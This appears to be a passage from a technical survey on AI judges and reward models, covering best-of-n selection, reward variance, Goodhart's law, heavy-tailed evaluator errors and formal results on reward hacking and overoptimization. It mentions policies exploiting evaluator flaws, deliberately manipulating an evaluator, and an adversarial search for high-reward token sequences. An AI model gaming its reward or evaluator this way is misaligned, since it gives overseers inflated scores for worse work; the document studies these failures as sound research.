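The reference labels in this test are scores from OpenAI's GPT-5, not human ratings or votes. They come from an earlier benchmark from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). GPT-5 scored each answer once from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The model's output was partly random at the setting they used, so a second scoring might have given different labels. This noise lowers the within-prompt correlation in particular, because answers to the same prompt differ little. It also makes the "best" answer look better than it is, so the 21 percent recovery probably understates how well the judge did.

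It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 that produced the labels, but then the model's correlation with its own labels would be only 0.47. Landesberg and Narayan used the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as judge on the earlier benchmark, and two of Landesberg's side results suggest it may have been the judge here too. GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with labels from GPT-5.2, close to the main figures, while GPT-5 reached a recovery of 80 percent in a test on 40 prompts.

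The gap between the two correlations doesn't depend on this one judge. Landesberg compared five named judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

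For every judge, the pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation. But the pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who picked one of these judges by its pooled correlation would have chosen well but expected too much from it. GPT-5.2's large lead may be partly because it is related to GPT-5, which produced the labels.

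Recovery in the table stays close to the within-prompt correlation, and a simple model explains why. Suppose that the true values of the answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evaluator's score is

*S* = ρ*O* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

where *Z* is random noise with the same bell curve and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. An answer with score *s* then has an expected true value of ρ*s*. Best-of-n selects the highest of n scores, so the expected value of the selected answer is ρ times the expected highest score. Scores and true values follow the same curve, so the expected highest score equals the expected value of the best answer. Recovery is therefore ρ, for any n. In the main test, the model predicts 27 percent, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the bell curve. The model also assumes that the noise is no worse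 among the highest-scoring answers than elsewhere, which may fail under stronger optimization.

Labels that involve no AI model give a similar result. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where every answer is either right or wrong, the pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was about 30 percent. The two correlations are closer here because only 30 percent of the variance in the labels lies between problems.

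Recovery, like correlation, depends on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt of the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The judge identified the bad answers almost every time, but it was no better at comparing the other four. Developers usually draw all n answers from one model, so their answers may be even more alike than those in the main test. In a pilot with four answers from one model, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2 percent, but the pilot had only 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

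Calibration, a common fix for AI judges, doesn't help them choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of the expensive labels. In its basic form, the curve never falls as the score rises, so it cannot move a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. When Landesberg applied it to the five judges, their pooled correlations rose by 23 percent on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

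Calibration is meant for comparing whole systems, and even the raw scores did this well. On the earlier benchmark, GPT-4.1-nano's average scores put pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's labels 91 percent of the time, and a version of calibration that also used answer length raised this to 94 percent. Four of the ten pairs were easy, though, because one of the five systems was the deliberately unhelpful one.

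### Ties and direct comparison

Part of the loss in the main test came from ties. The judge could return any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in about 67 percent of pairs. The labels tied in 16 percent of pairs. When the judge scored one answer higher, its choice matched the labels 67.6 percent of the time. If each tie counts as a coin toss, agreement falls to 55.2 percent.

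Twenty values can be enough. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent, while rounding it to 5 levels lowered it to 40.8 percent. A judge that gives most competent answers one of a few scores is probably closer to the 5-level case. But breaking ties does not by itself make the choices good. In a sample of 500 prompts, scoring each answer five times and averaging reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

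A more promising remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg compared this method with scoring each answer separately on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels differed. When shown the two answers in these pairs together, the judge almost always picked one, and 78.5 percent of its picks were right.

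The gain from comparing answers did not extend to choosing among four answers when the judge compared all six possible pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2 percent from separate scores and 12.3 percent from comparisons, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8 percent from separate scores and 68.6 percent from comparisons. An earlier analysis of four-answer prompts had shown a large gain from comparisons, but almost none of its prompts had comparisons for all six pairs.

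These conflicting results make it hard to say how much the format itself helps. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these raise recovery. The judge is also uncertain, and if the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, much of the improvement would be due to the stronger model. A developer who wants to use comparisons for best-of-4 should therefore test them on best-of-4.

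### How far apart the rewards are

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Training also uses the size of the differences between them, because the gradient weights each answer by how far its reward is from the prompt's average. A policy can therefore learn almost nothing from a reward model that orders every pair correctly but gives the answers nearly equal scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the *reward variance*. For a policy π and a prompt *x*, it is

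Var[*r*(*x*, *y*)] = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*))²] = ½ E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))²]

where *y* and *y*′ are two answers that the policy gives independently. The last expression is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, and a reward model scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The variance is 0.05. A second reward model scores the same answers 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. It orders them identically, so its pairwise accuracy is the same, but its variance is 0.0005, a hundred times smaller.

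The main theorem gives a lower bound on training time. Let *t* be the time that training needs to raise the policy's expected reward on some prompt by a fixed amount. Then *t* is at least proportional to

*V*^(−1/3)

where *V* is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds for any measure of reward, including the true quality of the answers, and it does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. Actual training may take longer still.

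The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. If the policy's likely answers all get almost the same reward, no direction of update looks much better than another. Training could still be fast if it soon reached a region where the gradient is large. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The parameters and the quality of the answers therefore stay close to where they started.

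A second theorem compares two reward models. The first ranks all possible answers perfectly but gives nearly identical rewards to those that the policy is likely to produce, so learning from it can be arbitrarily slow. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. The policy soon learns to give that answer, in a time at most proportional to one divided by the answer's starting probability. At almost any level of accuracy, the policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, but Razin and colleagues do not claim that accuracy is harmful.

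A third theorem shows that the best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to a good answer A, and another only to an equally good answer B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A. A single ranking of reward models, such as a benchmark's leaderboard, therefore cannot be right for both policies.

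The proofs assume that the algorithm takes infinitely small steps and uses the exact gradient, whereas real algorithms estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers. The second and third theorems also assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, unlike a neural network, in which the same parameters affect many answers. With the exact gradient, a developer could speed up learning by multiplying all rewards by a constant. With an estimated gradient, this also multiplies the sampling noise, and scaling the rewards did not change the pattern of results in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

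To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models put on the same scale. They used scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold score in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on answer pairs labeled by ArmoRM. Depending on the reward model, the pairs came from the policy itself for anywhere from 100 percent to none of the training prompts, and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, for the rest. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold score, which preserved its order but removed most of its variance.

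| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold score | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold score itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

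Training on the compressed gold score raised the policy's true gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold score directly. After one pass, the improvement in the gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the improvement, at 0.94.

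These coefficients rest on only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative signs are weak evidence about reward models in general. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. The clearest evidence that variance matters is the slow progress with the compressed gold score, which had perfect accuracy. The learned model with the highest accuracy on the dataset's answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own, and reward models of this type worked poorly for training, so high accuracy on a dataset may be a poor reason to choose a reward model.

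The advantage of high variance is speed. With longer training on a learned reward model, the gold score leveled off sooner than in training on the gold score itself, and sometimes fell, an example of overoptimization. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence from the original policy. Speed may matter more to a developer who stops after a few passes, but errors in the reward model become more important with longer training.

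High variance without accuracy isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the gold score. The reward model that produced the largest gold-score gains varied by policy, as the third theorem predicts.

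Razin and colleagues prove, however, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Compressing its scores doesn't change which answer is selected, as long as no ties appear. The compressed gold score would therefore be ideal for selection, even though it would work poorly in a short training run.

### Ratings and true-or-false verdicts

A developer training with an AI judge can change the spread of its rewards by changing the scoring scale. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two scales on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, such as a fact that a good answer should mention. The judge either marked each criterion true or false, depending on whether the answer met it, or rated how well the answer met it from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted combination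 of these results.

They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and compares each answer's reward with the others. If all eight rewards are the same, the policy learns nothing from that group. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, and the policy learns to avoid the two worst answers but not which of the other six is best. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs than true-or-false verdicts in all eight training settings, and fewer groups in which every reward was the same in seven of them.

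Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with two judges and tested the results on four sets of questions, for 16 comparisons in total. Ratings led to a higher average test score in 10 of them. Nine of the 16 differences are smaller than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average advantage of ratings is about 0.007. The largest difference is 0.032, on a set of research questions called ResearchQA, where the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 and repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.014. If the two scales were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would lead to the higher score in at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23 percent of the time.

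For both judges, the more accurate scale was usually less useful for training. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each judge's judgments with the majority vote of three stronger AI models. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons. Ratings tied less often than verdicts with both judges, so fewer ties may explain why ratings helped with the larger judge but can't explain why they didn't help with the smaller one.

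All the labels in this experiment come from AI models. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies and was also one of the three models that voted on the correct verdicts, so neither measure directly shows what people would prefer.

Some of the changes Zhang and colleagues made to the judge's instructions moved its accuracy and its usefulness for training in the same direction. Assessing all criteria in one call instead of one at a time lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the trained policies were worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The judge was often more accurate when it gave its verdict before its explanation instead of after, and this order produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings.

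## Why agreement on ordinary outputs may not survive optimization

Under premise 3, agreement on the old outputs does not bound an evaluator's errors on the new ones. How much this matters in practice depends less on the number of errors than on which outputs they affect and how much they raise the scores. Two models simple enough to solve exactly lead to opposite conclusions about how much it matters.

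### Random noise

Suppose that the true quality *Q* of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is

*S* = *Q* + *Z*

where *Z* is noise from another bell curve, independent of quality. Apart from the scale of the scores, this is the model that explained Landesberg's recovery figures. With *r* as the correlation between score and quality, an answer's expected quality is *r*² times its score, and best-of-n again gains *r* *m*_n, where *m*_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. If the noise varies as much as quality does, *r* is 0.707. The expected maximum of 16 draws is 1.77, so best-of-16 gains 1.25 standard deviations of quality, where a perfect evaluator would gain 1.77.

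Pairwise accuracy also follows from the correlation. The evaluator orders two answers correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their quality. Imagine plotting many random pairs, with the quality difference on one axis and the noise difference, rescaled to the same spread, on the other. The points scatter equally in all directions around the center. The wrongly ordered pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*), so the share of correctly ordered pairs is

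1 − arccos(*r*)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For *r* = 0.707, each wedge is 45 degrees wide. Together they cover a quarter of the circle, so accuracy is 75 percent. Conversely, a developer who measures an accuracy of 75 percent can infer a correlation of 0.707 and forecast the result of best-of-n for any n.

In this model, agreement with people is all that a developer needs from an evaluator. An evaluator with a higher correlation is better at every *n*, and quality never falls as *n* grows, because *m*_n keeps rising, roughly as √(2 ln *n*). The scores do overstate quality, since the answer that best-of-16 selects has an average score of 2.50, twice its average quality. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calls the part of the gain in score that comes from noise "pure gaming". That part is a share 1 − *r*² of the gain, which is half in this example, and the other half is a real gain in quality.

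The correlation also shrinks among the selected answers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with bell-curve noise it falls to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. With *r* = 0.707, the correlation within the top-scoring 1 percent of answers is about 0.30. The same range restriction affects comparisons of leading translation systems, and it does no harm here. A low correlation among highly selected outputs therefore isn't enough to show that selection has gone too far.

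### A rare flaw

Now suppose that the evaluator scores 999 outputs in 1,000 without error, and that the quality of these ordinary outputs follows the standard bell curve. The remaining output is flawed, with a true quality of −2, which is worse than about 98 percent of ordinary outputs. But the evaluator gives it a score of 6, which only one ordinary output in a billion exceeds.

The flaw hardly affects the correlation. Average quality and average score are both close enough to zero to ignore, so the covariance is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−2) × 6 = 0.987. The variance is 0.999 + 0.001 × 4 = 1.003 for quality and 0.999 + 0.001 × 36 = 1.035 for the score. The correlation is 0.987 / √(1.003 × 1.035), or about 0.97. Pairwise accuracy is 99.8 percent, because the evaluator only misorders pairs that contain a flawed output.

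Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever the sample contains one. All n outputs are ordinary with probability 0.999ⁿ, and in that case the selected output has an average quality of *m*_n. Otherwise its quality is −2. The expected quality is therefore

0.999ⁿ *m*_n − 2(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The last column of the table gives the result for the noisy evaluator with a correlation of 0.71.

| n | Chance of a flawed output in the sample | Average score selected | Average true quality | True quality with the noisy evaluator |
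|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.0 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −2.0 | 2.7 |

True quality peaks at about 2.1 near n = 80 and falls below that of a random pick at around n = 960, while the score keeps rising. The evaluator with the rare flaw looks far better than the noisy one by any measure of agreement, and it is the better choice for best-of-100, but the noisy one is better for best-of-1,000.

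Correlation and best-of-n differ in which outputs they count. A correlation gives every output the same weight. For best-of-n, let *u* be the share of outputs that score lower than a given output, and *q*(*u*) the average quality of outputs at that rank. The expected quality of the selected output is

∫₀¹ *q*(*u*) n *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

The factor n*u*ⁿ⁻¹ puts about 63 percent of the weight on the top 1/n of outputs. For n = 1,000 this is the top 0.1 percent, which in the example consists almost entirely of the flawed outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore proposes estimating true quality as a function of score rank in the top tail, which requires labels for outputs from that tail.

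How high the flawed outputs score matters more than how common they are. If the evaluator gave them a score of 2 instead of 6, about one ordinary output in 44 would score higher. A large sample would nearly always contain one of these higher-scoring outputs, and the chance of selecting a flawed one would not exceed 2 percent for any n. The correlation would be 0.99 instead of 0.97. The two evaluators would therefore look almost the same in a meta-evaluation but have opposite effects at n = 1,000.

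The meta-evaluation might not detect the flaw. A random sample of 500 rated outputs has a 61 percent chance of containing no flawed ones, and if it contains none, the measured correlation is exactly 1.

Training can take the same course as selection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a policy with three possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
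|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the original policy. If training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy, the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). With λ = 0.05, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86, because the policy gives A far more often than B. With λ = 0.005, C makes up 69 percent of the outputs and average acceptability drops to 0.55. The KL penalty delays the failure, but a developer who sees only the reward can't tell which value of λ is too small.

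### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. The noise model is an example of *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In the noise model, that means multiplying it by *r*². The correction makes the forecast accurate on average but doesn't change which output has the highest score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* expresses doubt that Goodhart's original law was about this effect.

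The rare flaw is a case of *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization leads to outputs where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because the evaluator has learned a simplification that works only in the range its training data covered, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to foresee because the change is sudden.

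In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for reward models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length. Optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The developers who tuned their summarizers to ROUGE for the DUC contests responded to a similar incentive. A policy could in principle also manipulate its evaluator deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as too weak to do this and warns that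 its results might not hold for models that could.

A correlation on ordinary outputs gives information about only some of these failures. It predicts the exact size of the regressional effect when the noise is simple. To find extremal failures, researchers need ratings of outputs from the extreme range, and to find causal ones, they have to change the proxy and see whether the goal changes too.

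### A good predictor that was a bad target

Doctors learned the difference between a predictor and a target through a treatment that harmed patients. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. The extra beats served as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

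The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would improve survival. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the treatment was known to work on the surrogate. They then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

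The trial did not refute the correlation between extra beats and death, so an insurer could still have used a count of extra beats to identify patients at high risk. But researchers had observed that correlation in patients whose extra beats reflected the state of their hearts. The drugs changed the beats in another way and had their own effects on survival. Ratings of a fixed set of outputs provide the kind of evidence the insurer needs. The doctor needed researchers to change the beats deliberately and count the deaths. The equivalent test of an evaluator is to optimize outputs for its score and then ask people to rate the results.

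The review also warns against the opposite mistake, arguing that doctors extended CAST's findings to patients with quite different heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack. Likewise, a failure under optimization is evidence about a particular combination of evaluator, policy and optimization method. The same evaluator may be a safe target for another policy or under weaker optimization.

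### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality kept rising in the noise model because very large errors were extremely rare, but other kinds of noise give different results. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as *t* grows, the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*ct*) for every *c* > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and keep only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs rises without limit.

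Both results follow from how an output most probably reaches a very high score. When quality and error follow the same bell curve, an output with a score of 10 most probably has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because one deviation of 10 is far less probable than two of 5. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most probably comes from one enormous error on an output of ordinary quality, so a high enough score contains no information about quality.

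El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case between the two. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, expected quality rises with the score up to a score of 1 and then stays constant. Selecting for still higher scores neither helps nor hurts, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, the correlation between score and quality can become negative among the highest scores, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. They suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of outputs than √(1/*r*² − 1), where *r* is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This limit is about half the outputs at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99, roughly the pressure of best-of-7. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict if the error follows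 a bell curve, but one cannot tell from the correlation which kind of error an evaluator has.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a policy behaves like the original almost all the time but very occasionally gives an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the original policy exceeds a reward of *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, and otherwise keeps the original proportions, gains more than 10 in average reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead exceeds 1,000,000 in one of every 100,000 outputs, it gains as much at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the reward followed a standard normal distribution, exceeding 1,000 in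 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 5,000. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also used a method for attacking language models to search for token sequences with especially high rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it one percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This is reassuring about extreme rewards, but 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about outputs that occur once in a million attempts, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

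An evaluator whose errors have light tails can still be unsafe. Other researchers had already observed overoptimization with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that it occurs because error and quality are not independent. In the rare-flaw model, errors are never larger than 8, but they depend on quality because they all fall on bad outputs. An AI judge that scores from 0 to 100 cannot have a heavy-tailed error in the strict sense, but it can give some bad answers 100.

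Kwa and colleagues give a further example, in which an evaluator is right on average at every level of quality and still fails. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 are scored with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others get their exact quality as a score. Very high scores come almost entirely from noise on mediocre outputs. The paper says that average quality approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the noisy outputs need the least noise to reach a high score. With independent noise, average quality could instead have risen without limit. If the noisy outputs were those with a quality between −3 and −2, average quality would approach −2.

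### Small average errors

A developer could try to rule out such cases by testing the evaluator on outputs from the same policy it will select from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this favorable situation in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assuming that the evaluator has a mean squared error of ε² on the policy's own answers to a prompt.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the policy, since the answer has to be among the n samples. The mean squared error on the selected answer is therefore at most nε², and the average size of the error is at most ε√n. In the rare-flaw model, ε² is 0.001 × 8² = 0.064, so ε is about 0.25. The average error is then at most 0.8 for n = 10 and 8 for n = 1,000, while the actual averages are 0.08 and 5.1. A small error on the policy's outputs therefore guarantees a small average error on the selected answer when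 n is small, but not when n is large.

Huang and colleagues compare the result with a better policy. Apart from constants and the range of the rewards, the loss relative to that policy is at most about

*C* log(1/ε) / n + √(nε²)

The *coverage* coefficient *C* measures how much rarer the better policy's answers are under the original policy. If the better policy always gives one answer that the original gives once in a hundred attempts, *C* is 100. As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly misjudged one. The best n depends on ε and *C*, which a developer rarely knows for each prompt.

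The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur. For any ε up to 1/4, Huang and colleagues construct a policy, an evaluator and a true reward for which the loss grows in proportion to √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors. An evaluator can therefore have low average error on test outputs from the right policy and still lead to a large loss. This is the worst case, and many evaluators with the same average error would do much better.

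A sufficiently accurate evaluator would be safe under any amount of optimization. If its root-mean-square error under the original policy is ε, its error on an output with probability *p* under that policy cannot exceed ε/√*p*, since a larger error would by itself push the mean squared error above ε². If a policy had only a thousand possible outputs, all about equally likely, an ε of 0.001 would limit every error to about 0.03. Language models have vastly more possible outputs, and the high-reward sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. Guaranteeing an error below 1 on that sequence would require an ε smaller than 10⁻²⁹⁰.

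*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies an even stricter standard, calling a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises its expected value can lower the expected true reward. An evaluator can rank every output correctly and still fail this standard. Suppose three outputs have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and an evaluator scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0.96. One policy always gives the middle output, for a true value of 1 and a score of 1.5. Another gives the best output 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent, so its true value and its score both average 1.2. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the expected score but lowers the expected true value.

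Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a policy can mix its outputs in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For answers to a single prompt, if neither reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added, so its correlation with the true reward is exactly 1.

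The result is different if the developer chooses among a limited set of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each room equally. A reward for cleaning two particular rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning that room than for cleaning both of the others. Skalse and colleagues presented a proof that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist for every finite set of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem to exclude some special sets.

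Their standard rules out any possible mistake, including ones that training would never make. For example, with the scores of 0, 1.5 and 2, training until the reward stopped rising would end at the best output. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimization actually does harm. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of experiments, optimizing the proxy past some point lowered the true reward. The rewards were random, so this figure is not an estimate for language models.

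Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward can fall as a policy is optimized for a proxy. The possible policies correspond to points in a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, moving from the interior in the proxy's direction increases both rewards at first. When the path hits a face, it must turn, and the new direction can reduce the true reward. This is less likely with a closer proxy, one whose direction is at a smaller angle to the true reward's.

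### Limiting the departure from the original policy

The negative results all depend on letting the optimized policy move far from the policy on which researchers measured the agreement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that correlation does provide a guarantee if the policy stays close. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 on the outputs of a base policy, and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

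For a system that gives one answer per prompt, the argument takes three steps. Rescale the score and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The score can then be written as

*S* = *rQ* + √(1 − *r*²) *W*

where *W* is everything in the score that is uncorrelated with true quality, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of *W* under a new policy can be at most √χ². Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average over the new policy's outputs of

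(new probability / old probability) − 1

Subtracting the largest possible contribution of *W* from the gain in score gives the theorem:

gain in *Q* ≥ (1/*r*) (gain in *S* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²))

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, whatever form the evaluator's errors take. For best-of-n, χ² is close to n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2 when n is large, so we can calculate the guarantee for both models above.

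| Evaluator | n | Guaranteed minimum gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, *r* = 0.71 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| | 16 | −0.20 | 1.25 |
| Rare flaw, *r* = 0.97 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| | 100 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| | 1,000 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

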